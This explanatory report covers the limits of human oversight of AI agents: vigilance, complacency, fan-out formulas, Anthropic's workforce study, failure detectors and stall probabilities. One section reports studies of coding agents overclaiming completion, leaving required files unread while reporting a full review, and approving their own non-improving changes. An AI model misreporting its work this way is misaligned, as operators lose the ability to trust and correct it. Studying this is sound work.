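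Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour of watching, then more slowly for the rest of the session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided most of it.

Mackworth's volunteers could miss the double step entirely because it was over in a second. A stalled run stays stalled until somebody notices, so a lapse of attention usually only delays the operator's response. Lapses do the most harm when a problem has a deadline, as the supplier's link did.

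Psychologists still disagree about why attention fades. The older explanation is underload, meaning the task is so dull that the mind drifts. In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for something closer to overload, in which constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. People rate these tasks as demanding and stressful, and their accuracy falls faster when the signals are hard to tell from the background. But people also report more mind-wandering as a watch goes on. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek therefore proposed in 2015 that people become less able to keep their mental resources on the task, rather than running out of them.

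The disagreement affects whether an operator should have other work to do between checks. Other work would help if underload is the cause, but it would make things worse if watching is already exhausting. An operator with several agents may face both underload and overload in one afternoon, with two hours of nothing to do followed by three requests at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) note that situation awareness can fall under heavy workload, because tasks compete for attention, and under light workload, because people get bored or complacent.

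### Trust in machines that are usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it has been working well. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with a flight simulator. Their volunteers steered, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults but sometimes missed them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

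Volunteers caught about a third of the faults that the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. The difference disappeared when they only had to monitor the engines, which suggests that complacency depends on where people put their attention when they have other work, as most operators of agents do.

When an agent becomes more reliable, its operator may check its work less carefully, so the number of uncaught mistakes may fall only slightly. In a hypothetical example, an agent goes wrong in 20 of 100 runs and a wary operator catches 16 of them, leaving four bad runs uncaught. An improved agent goes wrong in only five of 100 runs, but its operator has relaxed and catches a third of them, leaving three or four uncaught.

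In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She used Mackworth's work to argue that even a motivated person cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice. Control rooms often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Similarly, an operator who clicks "allow" dozens of times a day can do so without taking in what they are approving.

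### How many agents one operator can keep busy

Robot researchers have studied capacity as fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably well after its user looks away. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect similarly to work out how much free time a robot leaves its user for other tasks.

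Suppose an agent works usefully for 12 minutes, and the operator then spends three minutes reading its output and telling it what to do next. The whole cycle lasts 15 minutes and takes up three of hers, or a fifth of her time. She can therefore run five such agents by attending to each in turn. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

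The "+ 1" is the agent she is dealing with at the moment. The other four are working meanwhile.

Three agents would keep her busy 60% of the time, four 80%, and five all of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, she should oversee no more than three.

Operators also take time to respond. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula, to cover the minutes when a machine needs help and nobody is helping it:

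fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits three minutes for the operator to notice and respond, her fan-out drops from five to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1, or three. Other habits and delays lower it further, as these variations on the same example show.

| Situation | Neglect time (minutes) | Interaction time (minutes) | Waiting time (minutes) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
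| Operator responds at once | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| She takes 3 minutes to notice and respond | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| She also needs 3 minutes to recall the task | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2.3 |
| She responds at once but steps in after 4 minutes | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |

### The drone experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on missions to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, but their operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another.

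Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for an operator to notice a problem. They waited only 35 seconds on average while the operator helped another drone, and 82 seconds while the operator found and sent a solution. Delays in noticing problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, even though the operators were sitting in front of the screens and their only other task was to answer occasional questions from a simulated commander.

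Including waiting time lowered the formula's estimate of how many drones one person could handle in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four levels of computer help the participants had. The drop was smallest in the most automated version, in which the computer announced each weapon action 30 seconds ahead and carried it out unless the operator objected. Cummings and Mitchell call this management by exception. The operators stayed in their seats throughout, so someone in a meeting would probably take longer to notice a problem unless she received an alert.

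Participants did worst with a version that looked more helpful because it highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested ways to rearrange the schedule. They became so absorbed in fixing these future bottlenecks that they lost track of what the drones were doing. A dashboard that offers advice could distract operators in the same way.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The revised formula also somewhat underestimates how many drones one operator can handle, because it counts some time twice. While one drone waits in a queue, the operator is helping another, and the formula has already counted those minutes as interaction. Time lost to unnoticed problems doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers counted it only when the operator was doing nothing else.

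### Why the number varies so much

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots a person kept working by giving each participant 18, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were making progress at any time. Groups of eight raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze. The robots differed in how they handled obstacles. Simple robots stopped at the first one, bouncing robots glanced off it and tried to continue, and planning robots could see a short distance and find a way round.

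| Robot | Average active, dense maze | Average active, sparser maze | Average active, dense maze on a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The same kind of person could therefore run as few as one robot or as many as nine. Smarter robots helped most, and an easier maze also helped. A display that forced people to scroll reduced the number of active planning robots they could run by about a fifth. Any figure for how many agents a person can supervise should come with a description of the agents, the work and the screen.

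Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped. The results were too high because people in the races did not wait that long. They redirected robots heading for a dead end, and they gave short, safe instructions when they doubted a robot could manage more. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Fan-Out Revisited* with a new model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its user believes it can. In their experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. According to the new model, the shortfall grows as the user's belief becomes less accurate.

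The last row of the earlier example shows an operator who checks a 12-minute agent every four minutes. She gets little more than two agents' worth of work from a system that could provide five. An operator who leaves the same agent unchecked for 40 minutes can start far more runs, but those runs may be stuck or doing the wrong thing for most of that time.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula uses averages. It assumes that all the agents are alike, that they don't affect each other and that they need help at evenly spaced times. AI agents rarely meet these assumptions. One may work for two hours and then ask three questions in ten minutes. If three agents ask for help at the same moment and each needs three minutes, the last one waits six minutes. If the first has a bug that takes 20 minutes to understand, the last one waits 23. Two agents that edit the same code can also create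 work for each other, so after helping one, the person may have to go back to the other.

It also assumes that somebody can tell when useful work has stopped. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that quickly approaches its target while driving into a dead end. Judged by its distance to the target, the robot seems to be doing well, but it will have to drive all the way back out. Similarly, if a coding agent passes test after test with an unsuitable design, its true neglect time ended when it chose that design.

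A long neglect time does not always save the operator time. Olsen and Goodrich describe an imaginary robot that can work alone for a very long time, but only if its user first writes out the whole world and the goal in formal logic. Writing these instructions takes so long that the user gains nothing. The hours operators spend writing a detailed specification before every long run should count as interaction time too.

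These problems are worst for long runs, which are the ones operators would most like to run in parallel. If an agent works for five hours and the operator then needs 20 minutes to review the result, the formula gives 300 ÷ 20 + 1, or 16 runs. She could handle that many only if every agent did good work unattended, the runs finished 20 minutes apart, and she reviewed results all day without a break. In the ParallelPilot trial, developers with the dashboard averaged 3.25 agents at their busiest moment.

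### What it costs to switch

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recovering its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part. They could not observe the other three parts directly, since most of that work happens in the user's head, but one result suggests that choosing a robot and switching to it take real effort. They made the bouncing robots faster, so that each needed help sooner and people could run fewer at once. They estimated that each interaction took almost 40% more effort when people kept between four and five robots active than when they kept between one and two.

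Cummings and Mitchell also could not isolate the time an operator needs to reorient after switching drones, because their software recorded when she clicked on a different drone but not when she had understood its situation.

Office studies give some idea of how much time an interruption takes. In a study published in 2007, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft logged the computer use of 27 employees for two weeks. After an email or message alert, people spent nearly ten minutes on average on whatever the alert had led to, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to focused work on the original task. In 2011 Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers. The programmer started editing within a minute of returning to a task in only about a tenth of the sessions, and most looked around the code first.

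The Microsoft employees often switched to other programs before resuming their task, so the 10 to 15 minutes they took overstates how hard it was to recall. But they returned to work that was just as they had left it. An agent keeps working while its operator is away, so she has to learn what changed as well as remember what she wanted.

Time spent recovering context has a large effect on fan-out because it adds to interaction time, the denominator of the formula. In the earlier example, three extra minutes per visit reduce fan-out from 3 to 2.3. The formula also treats supervision as the operator's only job, so it leaves out the time she needs to get back into her own work after each interruption. If an agent asks ten questions in an afternoon, and each takes her one minute to answer and ten minutes to recover from, the questions take up an hour and 50 minutes of her time.

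### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what happens when nearly everyone in a company runs agents. The study draws on records of AI use, calendars, staff surveys and 17 in-depth interviews, among other sources. By August 2026, agents that employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study.

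Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. One piece of evidence is that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, whose title is an employee's description of the job.

The quantity of text also limits how much one person can monitor. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

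| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer at Anthropic would need more than ten full-time readers to read everything their agents produce. Nobody has to read every file listing and test log, but engineers could not supervise their agents by reading all the output as it appears. Their oversight therefore depends on choosing what to look at.

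Agents give the people overseeing them little help in deciding which requests to handle first. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues that an agent cannot judge when to interrupt its operator without a good understanding of what she is doing.

Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which the study calls meta-work. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. It includes ordinary management, such as writing specifications for groups of agents and reviewing an agent's performance. It also includes attempts to reduce the load with more automation, as when one employee had an agent sort requests from other agents. That agent may prevent many interruptions, but someone now has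 to check whether it is discarding the right requests.

### What the idle time shows

Idle time measured by the clock, like the 80% figure, can make the bottleneck look worse than it is. If an agent works for 12 minutes and its operator reads the result 48 minutes later, the agent has been idle for 80% of the hour. That delay causes no problem if she needs the answer only by the end of the afternoon. A session left open overnight also adds hours of idle time without adding any work for her, unless the calculation excludes such gaps.

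The idle share also depends on how many sessions people open. The operator in the fan-out example needs three minutes for each agent and is always busy. With five agents, each works for 12 minutes and gets her attention as soon as it stops, so none of them waits. If she opens 25, she needs 75 minutes to get round them all. Each agent still works for 12 minutes and gets three minutes of her time, so it waits for the other 60. The idle share rises from zero to 80%, but she still deals with 20 agents an hour and they get the same total amount of work done.

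An idle agent is cheap compared with an idle employee, so keeping a few spare can be sensible. Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A more useful measure would be how often important work was late because an agent was waiting for an answer.

The reading times and interviews suggest that attention may still be the bottleneck at Anthropic, and neither depends on how anyone counts idle hours. But the 80% figure does not mean that employees could get five times as much done if they answered faster. Anthropic is also unusual because it builds and sells the agents its employees use, and one employee described constant pressure to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

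### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and link intensive oversight to difficulty focusing and slower decisions. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

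Workers with a lot of AI to oversee reported moderately more strain: 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*. Respondents felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, and less productive beyond that.

This doesn't establish a limit of three agents, because a developer can have eight runs open in a single tool, and somebody with four tools may use each for a few minutes a day. The survey also can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Julie Bedard, who co-wrote it, told Axios that the team had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may well take on both more agents and more other work. The survey does cover fatigue, though, which fan-out leaves out. An operator could keep four agents busy all morning and be too tired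 to judge their work properly by three o'clock.

### Whether oversight wears away the skill it needs

Besides causing tiredness that passes after a night's sleep, overseeing agents may gradually weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Margaret Mitchell (not the co-author of the drone study) and colleagues make this argument, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to AI, in their August 2026 position paper.

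They argue that people who hand a task to an agent get less practice at the task, at weighing evidence and at spotting what looks wrong, so these people come to rely on shortcuts and approve more. They also argue that if developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work and train the next model on them, the model learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve even faster.

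The evidence covers parts of this chain. Studies of people using generative AI have found that they take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Initial research on essay writing found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts too, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. (Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so this support is not fully independent.)

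None of these findings shows a lasting loss of skill in people who supervise agents. Someone who lets a model write an essay may show less brain activity because she is doing less work. Shortcuts can be a sensible response to having too much to read, and people may drop them when the stakes rise. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility.

Many engineers in an earlier Anthropic study worried about losing the deeper skills of writing and critiquing code, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. One said it is harder to learn when a coding assistant can readily supply the answer. People who know the work are well placed to notice such a change, but they might mistake being out of practice for a permanent loss.

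Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, often partway through a multi-step plan. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but people may still get better at it. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt their agents more often could be a sign that some already have.

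An operator who has lost context and forgotten what a run is for can catch up in a few minutes by reading a good log. If she has lost skill and can no longer tell a sound analysis from a bad one, the log won't help, and she needs practice doing the work herself. A company could easily confuse the two problems, because in both cases she approves something she should have questioned.

### What would settle the question

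A convincing test of how many runs one person can monitor would randomly assign each operator to supervise one, three, six or 12 agent runs, using real tasks that take several hours. Operators would also have their usual other work to do. Researchers would plant different kinds of problems, such as a crashed job, a file about to expire and a plausible but wrong result, then record how long each operator took to notice them and whether the operator's corrections worked.

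The researchers would also hide the screens at unannounced moments and ask the operator what each run was doing, a method Endsley developed for testing pilots. Her answers would show whether she understood the situation before anything had gone wrong. The main measure should be how much correct work is finished by the end of the day, because an operator can keep 12 agents busy on the wrong thing.

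To test for lost skill, the researchers would have to follow the same people for months. Some would only supervise agents, while others would also regularly do part of the work by hand. Every so often, both groups would have to find errors in new material without help. If the first group got steadily worse and the second did not, Mitchell and colleagues would have much stronger support for their argument.

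The hardest part of testing this would be deciding how many problems to plant. If something goes seriously wrong in one run out of 20 and an operator handles six runs a day, she will meet a real problem about once every three days, so researchers would learn almost nothing from a one-day trial. Planting a problem every hour would give them plenty of data but keep her far more alert than she would be on an ordinary afternoon.

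## What an operator can infer from an agent's silence

Suppose an operator has heard nothing from an agent for 40 minutes. Under exception-based supervision, she would take the silence as a sign that the run is going well. An operator who watches every run would treat it as missing information and check on the agent. One who relies on approval requests knows only that no request has reached her, which could mean that the agent has taken no risky actions or that it has been idle.

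Silence here means no new message or alert has reached the operator. The agent may still be writing to a transcript that nobody is reading.

### What the same silence can mean

| State of the run | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Whether files or results are changing | Leave it alone |
| Waiting for a tool | The tool's own status page | Wait for as long as the tool normally takes, then investigate the tool |
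| Waiting for the operator | Unanswered questions or an idle prompt | Answer, or give the next instruction |
| Looping | Repeated actions with the same result | Stop it and fix the cause before trying again |
| Crashed | Whether the process still exists | Restart from the last saved point |
| Disconnected | The remote machine, by another route | Reconnect, and don't start a second copy |
| Finished without notice | Output files and exit code | Review the result |

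An agent's silence can have several causes at once. At 15:30 in the invented run, the agent's session was waiting for the operator while the training job was waiting for a machine. An operator who assumed the agent was working would have done nothing and lost the product list.

The right response to one state can do harm in another. Restarting is correct after a crash, but if the agent was three hours into a healthy training job, restarting discards that work. If the agent was only disconnected, restarting can leave two agents editing the same files or sending a customer the same email. But waiting too long wastes time if the agent has crashed and money if it is looping.

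Anthropic's autonomy study found that people often interrupt agents that seem stuck, but it doesn't show how many of those agents needed to be stopped.

### Telling a slow process from a crashed one

Computer scientists met this problem in distributed computing, where programs on separate machines cooperate by sending each other messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered a system with no limit on how slowly a program may run or how long a message may take. The programs also have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time limits. In such a system, no program can tell whether another has died or is just running very slowly, because a slow program can stay silent for any length of time.

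Under the assumptions of "Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process", a program cannot tell whether another program has stopped or is only running slowly. The paper proves that, as a consequence, if even one program may stop without warning, no procedure can guarantee that the others will always agree on a yes-or-no question.

Operators can usually infer more than this, because they know roughly how long some steps take. An agent reads a file in less than a second, so ten minutes of silence after a file read is suspicious. The supplier's website takes an hour to prepare a product list, so ten minutes of silence there is normal. Fischer and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out practical solutions, which can rest on realistic assumptions about timing. But when an operator has no idea how long a step should take, as when a job is queued for a rented machine,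 she cannot tell from the length of the silence whether the job is alive and has to ask the cloud service.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) accepted that any practical detector will make mistakes and worked out which mistakes a system can tolerate. They judged detectors on completeness, which means eventually suspecting every crashed process, and accuracy, which limits how often a detector suspects a healthy one. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

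Chandra and Toueg designed their procedures so that a detector's mistakes could delay a decision but never produce two conflicting ones. Similarly, if an operator restarts an agent because she wrongly thinks it crashed, she should lose some time but not pay a supplier twice. Chandra and Toueg mention one way to ensure this, used by a system called Isis. When Isis wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it forced the process to crash, which made the suspicion true. An operator can likewise stop the old run and cancel its access before she starts a replacement. She must do so for every part of the run, because closing a terminal does not stop a job on a cloud machine.

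### Timeouts, heartbeats and degrees of suspicion

The simplest failure detector is a timeout, which flags a possible failure after a fixed period without a signal. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) measures a detector by how quickly it notices real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. A shorter timeout catches real failures sooner but causes more false alarms.

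Heartbeats ease this trade-off. A healthy agent may produce no output for two hours during a training job, so a timeout based on output would have to be longer than that. But if the scaffold sends a heartbeat every minute whatever the agent is doing, a monitor can flag a possible failure after a few minutes without one. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for building distributed programs, sends heartbeats every second by default. According to Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, each heartbeat is a request that the other side has to answer, so it tests the connection in both directions.

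A monitor can also adjust its timeouts automatically. Chandra and Toueg outline a scheme in which a monitor that receives a message from a process it had marked as possibly crashed clears the mark and lengthens that process's timeout. For an agent with one unusually slow tool, this would prevent a daily false alarm, but the monitor would take longer to detect a real crash.

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the choice between "trusted" and "suspected" with a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. Their detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats and uses them to estimate the chance that a healthy process would stay silent for at least as long as the present gap. It then converts that chance into a score, φ (the Greek letter phi):

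φ = −log₁₀(chance that the next heartbeat would arrive even later than this)

A φ of 1 means a 10% chance, a φ of 2 means 1% and a φ of 3 means 0.1%. Suppose an agent's gaps average five minutes, with a standard deviation of two minutes. After eight minutes of silence, φ is about 1.2. After ten it is 2.2, and after 12 it is 3.6.

A score is useful because different levels can trigger different responses. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low score, it stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a moderate score, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high score, it removes the worker. For an agent, a low score might trigger an automatic check of the cloud job page, a higher score might send the operator a message, and only a very high score might trigger a restart.

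One week-long test of a failure detector used an internet link between Switzerland and Japan. One machine sent the other almost six million heartbeat messages, about ten a second, and 0.4% of them never arrived. The losses came in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. Neither machine failed during the week, so any detector that reported a crash within two minutes of silence would have raised at least one false alarm.

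The calculation assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution. This fits an agent's output poorly, because an agent may produce output every few seconds while it reads files and then none for five hours while it trains a model. A monitor that averaged the two would take too long to flag a stuck file read and would raise false alarms during training. It needs a separate expected gap for each kind of tool call, or a heartbeat that does not depend on what the agent is doing.

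### The chance that a silent run has stalled

The chance that a silent run has stalled depends on how common stalls are and how often healthy runs go quiet. Suppose 5% of runs are stalled, stalled runs are always silent, and 10% of healthy runs are silent for 15 minutes. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are stalled and silent, and 95 of the 950 healthy runs are silent too. A run that has been silent for 15 minutes therefore has a 50 ÷ 145, or about 34%, chance of having stalled.

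The silence has raised the chance that the run has stalled from 5% to 34%, which justifies checking the run, though it is still more likely to be healthy. If only 1% of runs were stalled, the same silence would raise the chance to about 9%. If the task were one in which 90% of healthy runs go quiet, such as training a model, the chance would rise only from 5% to 5.5%.

A longer silence is stronger evidence that a run has stalled. If only 1% of healthy runs stay silent for a full hour, a run that does has an 84% chance of having stalled. But by then the operator has lost an hour instead of 15 minutes.

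The example also shows that φ is easy to misread. Since 10% of healthy runs are silent for this long, φ would be 1. Hayashibara and colleagues describe this as a 10% chance that a suspicion is mistaken, but 66% of the suspicions in the example are mistaken. The 10% is the share of healthy runs that look suspicious, whereas the operator wants to know what share of suspicious runs are healthy.

A silent run is less likely to have stalled if it sends a heartbeat, and more likely if it doesn't. Suppose that 30 of the 50 stalled runs have crashed or lost their connection and send no heartbeat, while the other 20 are stuck but their processes are still alive. Of the 95 silent but healthy runs, 94 send a heartbeat and one has a network fault. A monitor could also check something outside the agent's control, such as whether the number of processed records is rising. Suppose it is rising in 85 of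 the 94 healthy runs and, misleadingly, in two of the 20 stuck ones.

| What the operator knows | Stalled runs | Healthy runs | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Silent for 15 minutes | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Silent, no heartbeat | 30 | 1 | 97% |
| Silent, heartbeat present | 20 | 94 | 18% |
| Silent, heartbeat present, record count rising | 2 | 85 | 2% |
| Silent, heartbeat present, record count flat | 18 | 9 | 67% |

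A missing heartbeat is strong evidence of trouble, but receiving one only partly reassures the operator, who also needs the record count to be reasonably sure that the run is fine.

How sure an operator should be of a stall before restarting a run depends on how much time each mistake would waste. If a training run is three hours in and another 15 minutes of waiting would show whether it has stalled, restarting a healthy run wastes 180 minutes and waiting on a stalled one wastes 15. Restarting then makes sense only if the chance of a stall is above 180 ÷ (180 + 15), or 92%. A missing heartbeat meets that standard, but silence alone falls far short. If the job saves its state every 30 minutes, a restart wastes at most 30 minutes and the threshold falls to 67% or lower, so the operator can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

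Waiting is riskier when a deadline is close. If the supplier's link expires in 15 minutes, the operator could lose the whole product list by waiting. In most cases the operator should spend two minutes finding out which state the run is in, rather than waiting or restarting.

### Life, activity and progress

A heartbeat proves only that the process sending it is alive. In the invented run, a heartbeat from the scaffold would have arrived all afternoon while the agent sat idle and the link expired. The operator also could not have learned anything from it about the training job, which ran on another machine.

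Operators therefore need to distinguish three kinds of evidence, each of which can come from somewhere other than the agent's own account.

| Evidence | What it shows | Independent measurement | Example from the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of life | A process exists and can respond | Heartbeat, or the cloud service's job status | The training machine answers |
| Activity | The process is doing something | Tool calls, processor use and network traffic logged by the scaffold or machine | The processor is busy |
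| Progress | The work is closer to its goal | Tests run by a separate program, or a count of finished items | The model's errors fall on sales data kept out of its training |

Progress on one part of a task can hide a lack of progress on another. For example, the model's errors could fall all evening without anyone fetching the product list, so a monitor has to measure progress on each requirement separately.

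An agent stuck in a loop is visibly running and active but makes no progress. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches an agent's code for cycles that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them. A quarter came from retries without a limit, 24% from repeated tool calls and 21% from agents that could talk to each other indefinitely. Almost all could exhaust the budget for model calls.

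One project's program requests a plan from a language model and tries again whenever it cannot read the answer, discarding the error and keeping no count of the attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding the line "Respond with a real output" and trying again. If the model keeps returning nothing, the conversation grows and each attempt costs more. A monitor that measured only activity would show both programs as busy.

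Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents get stuck. Hou and colleagues looked for code that could loop and didn't record how often it does. They also left out agents that do something different at every step and still make no progress, because nobody can find that behavior by reading the code.

Monitors can catch some loops while an agent is running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests limiting the total number of steps, to 50 for example, and checking for identical tool calls and for whether the agent's state has changed over several steps. It recommends turning each call and its inputs into a short code, so that a program can compare them with little computation. All these checks produce errors. Comparing calls would flag an agent that has good reason to ask a cloud service for a job's status every five minutes,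 and would miss one that changes a single word in a useless search each time.

A language model can judge less obvious cases. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used a model to label an agent as stuck if it entered an error loop or "failed to make meaningful progress for several steps". This definition covers searches that keep changing but are useless. The model must also decide what counts as meaningful progress, usually from a record that is mostly the agent's own words.

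### When the agent reports its own progress

Some stalled runs send encouraging messages, a case the probability example left out. These messages are worse than silence because they give the operator a reason not to check the run.

Later studies support the finding by Tang and colleagues that false reports usually claim success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in its collection overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had put the work on a different branch from the one the pull request used.

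An operator cannot treat the absence of a warning in a final report as evidence that the agent completed all the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents assigned a set of files to review left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs produced a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

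Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator can usually act on an agent's report that it is stuck but should check a report that it has finished.

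Asking the agent to check again is not a reliable test. In one session collected by Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to go back over a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent said that all ten items were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error, which occurred because the database lacked a column that the new feature needed.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether a better judge could prevent this mistake. They had an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up page to attract more users, while a simulator outside the agent's reach calculated sign-ups after each change. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but simulated sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

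Park and Choi then compared ways of deciding which changes to keep. The agent approved every change, so relying on its verdict left the page 19% below its best earlier result. A stronger model that judged from the page, the changes and its own past verdicts helped little. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the page worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. A gate based on the simulator's count kept only changes that raised sign-ups. When they switched to a task whose success was visible in the finished file, the judging model stopped accepting false progress.

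The experiment is a small pilot with one agent, and its "users" are a formula that rewards features such as a short page and a clear button. The judging model had no access to the formula, so its errors partly reflect a failure to infer the researchers' rules. But real users are also hard to predict, and reading a transcript more carefully still cannot reveal a fact that isn't in it. Park and Choi began the work after a six-week deployment in which an agent's loop approved every cycle it evaluated while measures of real use stayed flat.

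### Silent automation in the cockpit

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) argues that when a machine handles a growing problem without drawing attention to it, the danger comes from poor feedback rather than automation itself. One of the paper's cases is China Airlines Flight 006.

On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet on autopilot. At about 10:10 Pacific time, the automatic throttles moved to increase power. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right did not, and the flight engineer told the captain that it had flamed out. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot held it level with control surfaces on the wings because it could not use the rudder.

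For the next few minutes the crew tried to restart the engine while the aircraft lost speed. The captain then switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell out of control through cloud. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft had major structural damage, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

Norman emphasises that the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, which left the crew too little time to work out what was happening. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) that the captain had become preoccupied with the engine, failed to monitor his instruments and relied too heavily on the autopilot. The two accounts are compatible. The crew knew that an engine had failed, but they did not notice how much the autopilot's corrections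 were masking the effect.

The information was available in the cockpit, because an autopilot of this kind turns the pilots' control wheel, but a visible sign does little good if nothing draws attention to it. Norman found the same problem in a fuel leak on another aircraft, where the pilots noticed the turned wheel only after the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. The engineer missed the wheel's position again in an informal simulator re-enactment, even though he had read the incident report.

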